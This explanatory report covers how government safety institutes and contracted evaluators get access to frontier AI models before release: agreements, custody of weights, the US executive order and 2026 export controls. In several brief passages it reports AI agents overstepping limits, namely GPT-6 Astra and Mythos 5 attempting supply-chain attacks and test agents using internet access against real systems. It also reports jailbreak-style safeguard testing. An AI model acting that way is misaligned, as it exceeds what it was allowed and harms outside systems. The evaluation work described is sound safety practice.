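# Model Access for Government Safety Institutes and Outside Evaluators Before an AI Model Is Released

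## Who tests a model before release, and what access means

Developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those that power ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) often let outsiders examine a new model before the public can use it. This is called pre-deployment or pre-release testing. Some testers work for governments, and others work for private firms or non-profits that have an agreement with the developer. In Britain and the United States the arrangement is voluntary, so testers see only what the developer has agreed to show them.

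Developers also test their own models, usually with more access to the internals than outside evaluators get. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders have good reason to distrust companies "checking their own homework", as other industries recognized long ago. It says publishing more would not resolve that distrust, because many of the details that bear on safety are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) adds that speed and commercial pressure can leave even a well-meaning developer with blind spots.

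Government testers also bring knowledge about weapons and hostile states that companies lack. The AI Security Institute listed this among the benefits of state testing in its October 2024 post, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It also warned that the science was still too young for an outside test to certify a model as safe.

### The testers

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at an international summit in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and reports having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. It has no power to demand a model. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute relies on companies' goodwill, and that changing this would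 take legislation.

Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards. According to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI is the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing, and experts from other agencies may take part. In August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that another agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals-intelligence service, was taking a key role in a new voluntary testing programme.

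Neither institute's total counts only tests done before release. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some on models that remained unreleased, but that total also includes tests done after release. UK AISI assessed 30 models in its first two years, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on that work, covers models released as far back as 2022, before the institute existed.

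The private testers are contracted evaluators, which examine a model by agreement with its developer. METR measures how far an AI can carry out substantial general-purpose tasks. Apollo Research looks for scheming, where a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Irregular focuses on cybersecurity. Hurel and her co-authors cover these organisations, but not government testers, in their study for the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank. Google supported the study. Much of what they describe also applies to government testers, since passwords and files work the same way for any tester.

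### What the tests look for

Testers broadly assess what harm a model could help people cause, how it tends to behave when acting on its own, and how well its safeguards work.

Tests of dangerous capability check whether a model could, for instance, help someone build a biological weapon or automate a cyberattack. A common format in cybersecurity is "capture the flag", in which the model must find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system, usually by breaking in. A program can score the result automatically. Other tests compare people using the model with people using only ordinary tools such as internet search. Those studies take far more time, so evaluators save them for the cases that worry them.

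Evaluators test a model for harmful tendencies (researchers say "propensities") because a model that can do harm may not be inclined to. They place the model in a situation where deception or sabotage would be advantageous and watch what it does. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install.

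Evaluators test a model's safeguards, meaning whatever stops it from giving harmful help, by attacking them. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four UK AISI experts in London asking a chatbot in various ways for help making anthrax. When it declined, they used their own algorithm.

A safeguard test needs the model's safeguards switched on, exactly as they will be for the public. In a capability test, those safeguards get in the way, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. For this reason, NIST notes, developers frequently give CAISI models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed.

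### From a prompt to the weights and back

To ask an unreleased model a question, a tester uses a program that sends the question, called a prompt, to an endpoint. An endpoint is a network address that accepts prompts and returns answers. The program also sends a key, a long secret string that identifies the tester's account. The server at the endpoint checks the key before accepting the prompt.

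A safety classifier, a smaller model that can block prompts, may then check the prompt. If the prompt passes, the server runs it through the model's weights, the numbers (typically billions of them) that the model learned in training. This calculation gives a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The server picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. A second classifier may check the answer before the server sends it to the tester. The server may also keep a record of the exchange under her account.

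Strictly speaking, a model is only the weights and the design that arranges them. A system is the model together with its filters, interface and settings, and one model can be used in many systems with quite different risks. Brundage and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about a whole system from a test of one part. A model that answers a dangerous question when tested without filters may be used in a product whose filter would have caught it. A chatbot with good filters may also share its weights with a product that has weaker ones.

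The safeguards are in different places. Training a model to refuse changes its weights, and so changes which answers are probable. The classifiers are separate programs on the server, and account monitoring depends on the key and the records. Anyone who obtained only the weights would therefore get the refusal training but not the classifiers or the monitoring.

Before release, evaluators often test a checkpoint, a set of weights saved at one point in training, and the developer may continue training the model afterwards. In November 2025, for example, UK AISI ran alignment tests on what it called a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. How well such results apply to the released model depends on how much the developer changed between the snapshot and the launch.

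Testers also build part of the system themselves. When they test a model as an agent that can take actions as well as write text, their software carries out the commands the model returns, often inside a simulated network. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute had given agents internet access during a cyber test, and that in a small number of runs the agents used it against real systems. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. These controls are all on the tester's side, and they would matter just as much if the weights stayed with the developer.

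### Three questions about access

A statement that an institute "had access" to a model does not specify what the testers could do with it, where the weights were kept during testing, or who controlled the accounts and keys.

A tester's access ranges from black-box (sending prompts and reading answers) through grey-box, which opens up some of the internals, to white-box, where the tester can see and change all of them. These labels describe the depth of access but not where the model is held. Hurel and colleagues define white-box access as including full access to the weights, which a tester might have either by reading them on the developer's machines or by holding a copy. A developer could also limit a tester to black-box access on the tester's own server by installing the model inside sealed software that accepts only typed questions.

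The weights might be stored in the developer's data centre, on machines it rents from a cloud company, on the tester's hardware or on a classified government network. The choice affects the risk of theft, but a government tester must also consider its own secrets, because every prompt sent to a developer's endpoint passes through the developer's systems and a good test of weapons knowledge may itself contain secrets. UK AISI's staff noted in 2024 that working out detailed routes to harm often requires highly sensitive information about those routes and the people who might use them. CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified environments, though NIST did not specify in its announcement whose machines hold the weights there.

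Whoever controls the accounts and keys can grant access to the model and end it. If the developer issues the keys, it can limit how many prompts a tester sends, record them and cut off access immediately. If the tester's organisation hands out logins to its own staff, the developer may not know exactly who is using the model. Keys must keep working until testing is finished. UK AISI's 2024 scheme allowed one to two weeks for a light round of automated tests, including reporting, and several weeks for the deepest kind. Someone must then remember to cancel the keys. Hurel and her co-authors treat forgotten access as a separate risk category from stolen passwords and theft of the model.

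### Served versions and transferred copies

A **served version** of a model is one that outsiders can query while its weights stay on systems the developer controls. A **transferred copy** is a set of the model's weights on systems that someone else controls.

The difference between a served version and a transferred copy is who controls the machine the model runs on, wherever that machine is. A model on a machine in a government basement would still be a served version if only the developer's engineers could administer the machine. A model on a cloud server that the tester rents and runs would be a transferred copy, even if that server stood in the same building as the developer's own servers.

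The difference is clearest after a theft. If a thief steals a tester's password for a served version, the thief can use the model, subject to the server's speed limits and any filters the developer has left on that account, until somebody notices and revokes the password. After that, the thief keeps only the answers already collected. Such thefts are routine in ordinary computing. In August 2025, Google's security researchers reported that attackers had stolen the access tokens of Drift, a sales chatbot, and used them to extract large volumes of data from the companies that had connected it to their customer records.

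If a thief copies the weights, the developer cannot revoke access to them. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model indefinitely, without the developer's classifiers or record-keeping. The copied model will still have been trained to refuse some requests, but whoever holds the weights can change that with further training. The maker of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals in 2023, took a model whose weights were public and, by his own account, trained it on data about malware. A thief could do the same with stolen weights.

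The best-known leak of a transferred copy is that of Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta distributed the model, including its weights, to outside researchers it had approved. The full model then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network in which each person who downloads a file also passes it on, so there is no central copy to delete. Hurel and colleagues class this as accidental exposure and blame human and technical error as well as weak protection. The case shows that approving the recipients was not enough to prevent a leak, but it is limited evidence about evaluators because LLaMA went to a range of researchers and not to a safety institute under contract.

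A served version can still cause harm. A thief with a login to a model that lacks safeguards could gather dangerous material in an afternoon, and cancelling the login would not take it back. Answers can also help a rival build an imitation through distillation, which means training a new model on large numbers of another model's outputs. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's models. But distillation produces only an imitation of the original, and it takes sustained querying, which the developer has a chance to spot.

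Developers limit access partly because of these risks and partly to protect trade secrets. A tester with deep access would learn something about how a model was designed and trained, which is valuable information to competitors. Outsiders find it hard to tell which motive is behind a given refusal. The security argument is sound in principle, but there is little public evidence that evaluators leak models. Hurel and colleagues concede that some of the threats they list are hypothetical and that their real-world examples need not involve evaluators. They do not think the risks justify a blanket restriction, and would rather match the protections to the kind of access each test needs.

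For now, each developer settles the terms of access privately with each tester. Brundage and colleagues observe that when developers grant access to non-public information, they usually do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They also observe that developers can strongly influence when a test happens, what it covers and what gets published.

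## The agreements under which testers get access

Most public information about these private terms comes from announcements, a few short memoranda and one presidential order. These usually show who will test and roughly when. They contain far less about whether testers get an account or a copy of the model, where the model is hosted during the test, and what testers must delete afterwards.

### Britain's voluntary arrangement

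UK AISI has tested models with developers' consent since its launch at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told an MP in a parliamentary answer that the institute tests models before and after release, "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers" (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). The government has also signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the texts are on its website (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Such memoranda record what the two sides intend to do and usually create no legal duty.

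The UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, from July 2025, has a section on exchanging technical information. Under this section, the two sides' work "may include" a new information-sharing programme between OpenAI and UK AISI, and joint safety research, but access to models is not guaranteed. The memorandum is "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements". The last phrase leaves room for a separate contract between OpenAI and the institute, which would probably contain the rules on confidentiality, passwords and deletion. Neither side appears to have published such a contract.

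Google DeepMind committed itself to more in the UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, from December 2025, agreeing to give UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". The phrase leaves open whether access comes before release, whom the institute has priority over, and whether "technical access" means prompts, internals or weights. The two organisations signed a research agreement at the same time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes that agreement as covering "shared access to data and ideas", while Google DeepMind (2025) also listed its proprietary models among the things it would share. Neither organisation specified whether sharing access to a model meant issuing a login or sending a file.

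In May 2026, Microsoft also announced agreements with UK AISI and CAISI to work together on testing its frontier models and assessing their safeguards (*Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*).

For months the government would not say which developers gave the institute early access. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had matched what Google DeepMind had provided for Gemini 3. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government does not give a running commentary on models under test. Asked about xAI's Grok in March, Narayan (2026) cited "commercial and security sensitivities" as the reason.

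He said more on 8 July, when he gave evidence to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. According to the official record, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), he named Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI as developers that let the institute evaluate their closed models before deployment. Asked whether that meant all their models or only some, he said he did not know about the first generation, but that the institute had evaluated "all the core frontier models" among the recent ones. He did not define "core". He also did not mention xAI, Meta or Microsoft, so his answer does not show whether they allow the same access.

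Charlie Maynard, the MP questioning him, doubted that this access was good enough. He said the institute had been unable to verify how well the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked, and had produced only interim results from a shortened testing window for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Narayan disputed that the institute had been unable to evaluate the models, pointed to the results in the companies' own safety documents, and offered the committee more detail.

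The two accounts are compatible, because an institute can run a long list of tests and still not see the version that goes on sale. Testers have also had short access periods before. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that UK AISI and Apollo Research each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. UK AISI's own 2024 scheme had allowed one to two weeks for even a light round of automated tests. No published British document sets a minimum access period.

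Narayan called Britain's ability to get hold of the models "very tenuous" and agreed when Maynard put it to him that Britain could not stop a release. Parliament has also had some trouble examining the arrangement. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to the institute's director that it needed a meeting to finish its inquiry, and that the one it had requested in July was still unconfirmed after almost two months.

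### The American agreements of 2024 and 2026

The first American agreements date from August 2024, when NIST announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each set up a framework for the institute, now CAISI, to receive "access to major new models" before and after their public release. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on safety improvements. NIST did not define "major" or say how many days before release the institute would get access.

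The work continued after the change of president. In September 2025, NIST (2025) reported that CAISI and UK AISI had together found security problems in both companies' systems, and referred readers to the companies' blog posts for the improvements that followed.

In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which allow for classified testing and for evaluators from other agencies. NIST said at the same time that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson described the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic as "ongoing" under "updated MOUs".

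It is hard to establish what the renegotiation changed, because neither the old agreements nor the new ones appear to be public. NIST's two announcements differ in emphasis. In 2024, NIST wrote about safety risks, how to reduce them, and working with the British. In 2026, it wrote about national security and understanding the state of international AI competition, and did not mention Britain. It also described the new agreements as flexible enough to keep up with rapid advances in AI. This flexibility is sensible when models change every few months, but it might also let a developer and CAISI change the form of access without announcing it.

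Neither announcement covers deletion or how long testers may keep a model or their records of it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing and did not include every frontier company.

The Commerce Department's page about the 2026 agreements disappeared within days of the announcement, according to a Reuters story in ARY News, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The link later redirected to CAISI's site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately responded to questions. The announcement had also appeared on NIST's site, and nothing suggests that the agreements themselves lapsed.

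### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework under which developers would submit their most capable models. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, is listed only among the bodies to consult.

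The framework applies to a "covered frontier model", which the order defines only by a classified threshold. The order leaves "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and, as appropriate, others in the War Department. NIST is not on that list. "Determination" could mean setting the threshold, deciding that a particular model has crossed it, or both. Since the threshold concerns cyber capability, a model that raised concern only because of its knowledge of biology would seem to fall outside the order, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

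A participating developer can first ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The developer also works with the government to choose those partners, which get the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

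Under the order, the government gets access before the trusted partners, who get it before the public. News reports, including Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, have instead described the government's 30 days as running up to public release. Because the developer can keep changing the model while the partners have access, a government tester may see a checkpoint some way from the finished product. Thirty days is also the maximum, so a developer that offered two days would comply with the order.

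Government access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk (the danger that someone with legitimate access misuses it), intellectual property, use and non-disclosure. The drafters evidently expected developers to worry about leaks from inside government. The order names these topics but leaves the requirements themselves to the framework. Section 3 does not mention weights, copies, retention or deletion. It also does not specify how access ends after day 30, such as by cancelling a login or destroying a file.

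Under two further clauses, nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing or clearance of new models, and the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States. A developer whose model leaked from a government system would therefore have to rely on a contract or some other law. The Congressional Research Service raises the concern that gathering sensitive details of models in federal systems could make those systems a target. It also expects participating companies to face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and the results of their own adversarial tests.

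### The unpublished framework

The framework was supposed to supply the missing terms. An official told Axios that the administration had finished it by the August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The order classifies the benchmarking but not the framework, so observers had expected the framework to be available to read. The official said the government would not necessarily share a document with everyone just because it was unclassified.

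On 4 August officials went through the framework with a larger group of companies that included Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported, citing three people, that the White House planned to give the details only to companies in the process. Companies without an invitation did not know the details, and it was unclear whether a foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner. More than a month later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration still had not released the framework.

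The scheme may not feel voluntary to developers. Forlini recounts that in June the government used export controls to effectively take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, then worked with the company on the models' security before they returned. The government also worked closely with OpenAI ahead of GPT-5.6 in July. A company that has seen a competitor temporarily lose a product may not feel comfortable refusing a request for early access, whatever the order says about licensing.

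The administration has since obtained another set of voluntary promises. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor whether the companies kept their promises.

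### CAISI in late 2026

As the NSA's role grew, CAISI lost much of its public role. In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected the same month in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

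The pause may not have been total. The centre's web page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. CAISI cannot have finished the assessment before mid-June, so either it came out just as the pause began or the pause allowed reports on foreign models. Such a report is little help in learning how the government tests American models before release, because testers can download an open model without asking anyone.

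ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, gives the most detailed account of the centre's later condition. The government had hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was now also acting director. Two anonymous former officials said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

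Critics told the Associated Press that politics might now shape decisions on matters such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that the centre might soften its findings to suit the industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could give it more prominence and perhaps more money. Outsiders have no good way to check either prediction while the centre publishes no reports. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* had already argued in July that American vetting had little influence on outcomes. It cited the dismissed director, the missing web page and the halted reports as signs of how easily the administration could sideline the centre.

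CAISI has also changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but this report uses the older, more familiar name. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators and leading "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security. The order gives the classified benchmarking to other agencies.

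So a developer may deal with CAISI on a model under one agreement and with the NSA on the same model under the framework. No public document specifies whether the outside officials who join CAISI's tests only observe, get their own logins, or have their own copy of the model.

### Europe's written rules

The European Union is unusual in having published rules on access, which appear in two documents with different legal force. One, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, is voluntary, and developers that sign it use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code calls on signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access to a model, information about it and time to test it.

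Under the Code, "appropriate" can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", but the Code does not specify what any of these requires. Charnock and colleagues propose a level of access for each. Best practice would be black-box access with minimal information, which they think might suit a minor update or a low-risk model. The state of the art would be grey-box access with substantial information, for a model with a significant jump in capability. More innovative processes would involve white-box access with comprehensive information, for the largest advances or where a release decision depends on the result.

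This is the paper's own interpretation, and it shows how little "appropriate" access can require. If the three standards are alternatives, a developer could let testers type questions and read typed answers, give them hardly any background, and still describe the access as appropriate. The same problem applies to the time testers get. The paper found that this ranged from no access before release to more than 20 business days.

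Unlike UK AISI and CAISI, the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, has a legal power to evaluate models. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it may do so if a developer's documents have not settled whether it complies with the Act, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. From August 2026, if a developer fails to give access, the Commission can also fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

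Article 78 of the same Act requires the authorities to protect what they obtain and to delete the data they collect once they no longer need it. Published duties to delete are rare in this field, but this one refers to data in general and does not mention model weights. Because the Act governs models on the EU market, Article 92 is chiefly a means of investigating released models and does not give the AI Office routine access before release.

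### Contracted evaluators

Charnock and colleagues list the legal protections a developer can write into its contract with a private evaluator: a non-disclosure agreement, an engagement letter setting out the job, and rules on what the evaluator may do during the test. They also recommend accounts that expire after a set time, which would deal with the forgotten logins that worried Hurel and her co-authors. These proposals come largely from other industries and don't show how common such terms are in AI.

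An industry standard called AEF-1 tries to set a minimum level of access by requiring "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The access required depends on what is being evaluated, so an evaluator studying a model's internal workings would need more than a chat window. Someone still has to judge what is sufficient, and the developer controls the model in the meantime.

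METR has disclosed more than most testers about payment and publication. It says it takes no money from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. In its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR said it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text because it contained sensitive information. METR added that none of its other published reports had needed such approval. The episode shows how greater access can reduce a tester's independence, since OpenAI told METR more than developers usually had and in return gained a say over what METR could publish.

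The published promises, side by side, look like this:

| Arrangement | Access | Timing | Custody and deletion | Is the text public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK and OpenAI, 2025 | Exchange of technical information | No dates in the section on exchange | Not covered in that section | Yes |
| UK and Google DeepMind, 2025 | "Priority technical access" | No dates in the access clause | Not covered in that clause | Yes |
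| CAISI with OpenAI and Anthropic, 2024, since renegotiated | "Access to major new models" | Before and after release | Not in the announcement | Announcement only |
| CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, 2026 | Evaluation, often with weaker safeguards or none | Before and after release | Classified settings possible; nothing on deletion | Announcement only |
| Executive Order 14409 | "Access to covered frontier models" | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners | Headings for security terms; nothing on deletion | Yes |
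| August 2026 framework | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| EU Code of Practice | "Appropriate" access | "Appropriate" time | General rules on securing weights | Yes |
| EU AI Act | On request, by API or other technical means | Mainly after release | Authorities must delete data they no longer need | Yes |

### The dispute over secrecy and voluntary terms

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the executive order gives one official too much authority. On its reading, the NSA's director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts in a position to catch a mistake. It also criticises the lack of published criteria for becoming a trusted partner, a status that brings early access to the most advanced models.

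One proposal is to use federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. They already have secure facilities and staff who do this kind of work, and they don't depend on developers for money. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. According to the proposal itself, an extra assessor would take time and resources, and the window is at most 30 days. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The centres already work with the agencies whose judgement they would be checking, so they would be better placed to find technical errors than to resist political pressure.

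Others object to the secrecy itself. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, wrote that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for a technology this important. His objection is strongest for companies outside the process, because they cannot prepare for terms they have never seen.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests, the results and the products secret, but it hardly applies to the terms of custody. If the American government published a threshold, developers would know how to keep a model just below it, and hostile states would learn which capabilities the government fears most. Developers will also show testers more if they trust them not to reveal unreleased products, which is presumably part of what Narayan meant by commercial sensitivities. But a government could state that it tests only through accounts on the developer's servers, or that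 it destroys any copy within a fixed number of days, without revealing much that would help a thief or a competitor.

The case for voluntary terms is more practical. Narayan told the Business and Trade Committee that Britain was the only country besides the United States with early access to closed models from all three companies. As far as he knew, no country outside the United States had obtained early access by passing a law. He argued that Britain had gained its access by building an institute good enough that developers wanted to work with it, and that anyone proposing a different method should show that it would do better. He added that a power to block releases would not reach capable Chinese models, which were spreading anyway. The developers are mostly American, so a demanding British law might lead them to offer Britain less.

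According to the Congressional Research Service, the main weakness of the voluntary approach is that major developers may decline to take part, or the review may be too short to find the risks. Narayan did not rule out legislation, and eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) notes that any British law would have to specify whether it covered only the underlying model or also an agent with its tools, passwords and network access. Narayan's argument concerns how a government obtains access, so it is not a reason to avoid publicly setting the conditions that apply once a developer has agreed, such as a minimum testing period or a date for deletion.

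## Which government may test a model first

In 2026 the American government joined developers in deciding who tests a model, and more than once its decision depended on the tester's nationality. Narayan spoke as if the developer alone makes that decision.

### The June export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Three days later the US government put export controls on both through a Commerce Department directive, which Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called rare.

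According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a directive that took effect immediately required the company to keep foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards and led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tried the same tasks on less capable models, including China's Kimi K2.7, and reported that they could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration, though it had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. If so, the ban kept little from foreigners that they couldn't get elsewhere, at least for this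 technique.

Anthropic then trained a new safety classifier, which it said blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 did not. Anthropic was still working with the government to decide which other American and foreign partners could use Mythos 5, so the government still influenced access after lifting the controls.

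City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that Downing Street had spent days lobbying Washington for an exemption from the ban, but that a source had told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment. American officials had indicated that they were more likely to relax the ban for everyone.

OpenAI was affected as well as Anthropic. On 26 June it said it was restricting the release of its new model at the administration's request, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to a memo that Axios cited from The Information. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cited a CNBC report that developers needed government approval for their lists of early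 partners. The White House described participation as voluntary.

It is unclear whether the June directive interrupted UK AISI's testing. British officials are foreign nationals under American law, and Anthropic mentioned no exception for allied governments. Anthropic said it had suspended access "for all users", but it also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the new safeguards, which it developed only after the shutdown. At least one government's testers must therefore have had access to the model between 12 and 30 June. Anthropic did not mention UK AISI in its account.

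Both models were already out when the directive arrived, so any interruption would have affected work after release. AISI (2026) reported that in July it identified an incident in its cyber tests in which Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack on real software. The institute had therefore used the model by then, but the tests may have taken place earlier.

### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

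Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting UK AISI test it first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to submit the model but gave access to similar American organisations. ITPro described this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. According to the Financial Times, British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

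*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that it had not had access to Mythos 5.1. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the previous week, before its public release. Anthropic had not replied to ITPro when the story appeared.

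In its launch announcement, which Stan quoted, Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 to "a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was coordinating with the US government to add domestic and international partners. This explains why British customers could not have the model, but not why British government testers could not, because UK AISI had tested Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had also restricted that model to selected American organisations. Ticong (2026) pointed out the inconsistency in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* and asked what had changed.

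On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan, who relayed the story, added that a British official had confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. Politico traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity policy.

A senior administration official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before developers shared their models with partners. The official called this "our policy with every new frontier model" and cited the fact that the companies were American. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. The White House did not reply to either outlet.

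Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connected the request to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. He wrote that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Neither company had confirmed the report to ITPro when he published.

The request may not fully explain why Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that the White House ordered companies in September to stop sharing models, and that this prompted Anthropic to hold back Mythos 5.1. But the model came out on September 1, so the order must have come either earlier than Butcher suggested or very suddenly. Politico reported more cautiously that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far.

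UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release at about the same time, which also casts some doubt on the claim that the policy covers every new model. The claim could still be true if American testers had already finished with Astra, because the reported request only delayed British testing and did not forbid it. Anthropic may also have had another reason for its decision. It paused some external cyber evaluations after the incident in UK AISI's tests, according to Ticong, though she did not report that this was why it withheld Mythos 5.1.

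### Britain's access since October

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story about that report, said American developers could again give Britain early access to their models for safety testing without getting into trouble with the administration. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

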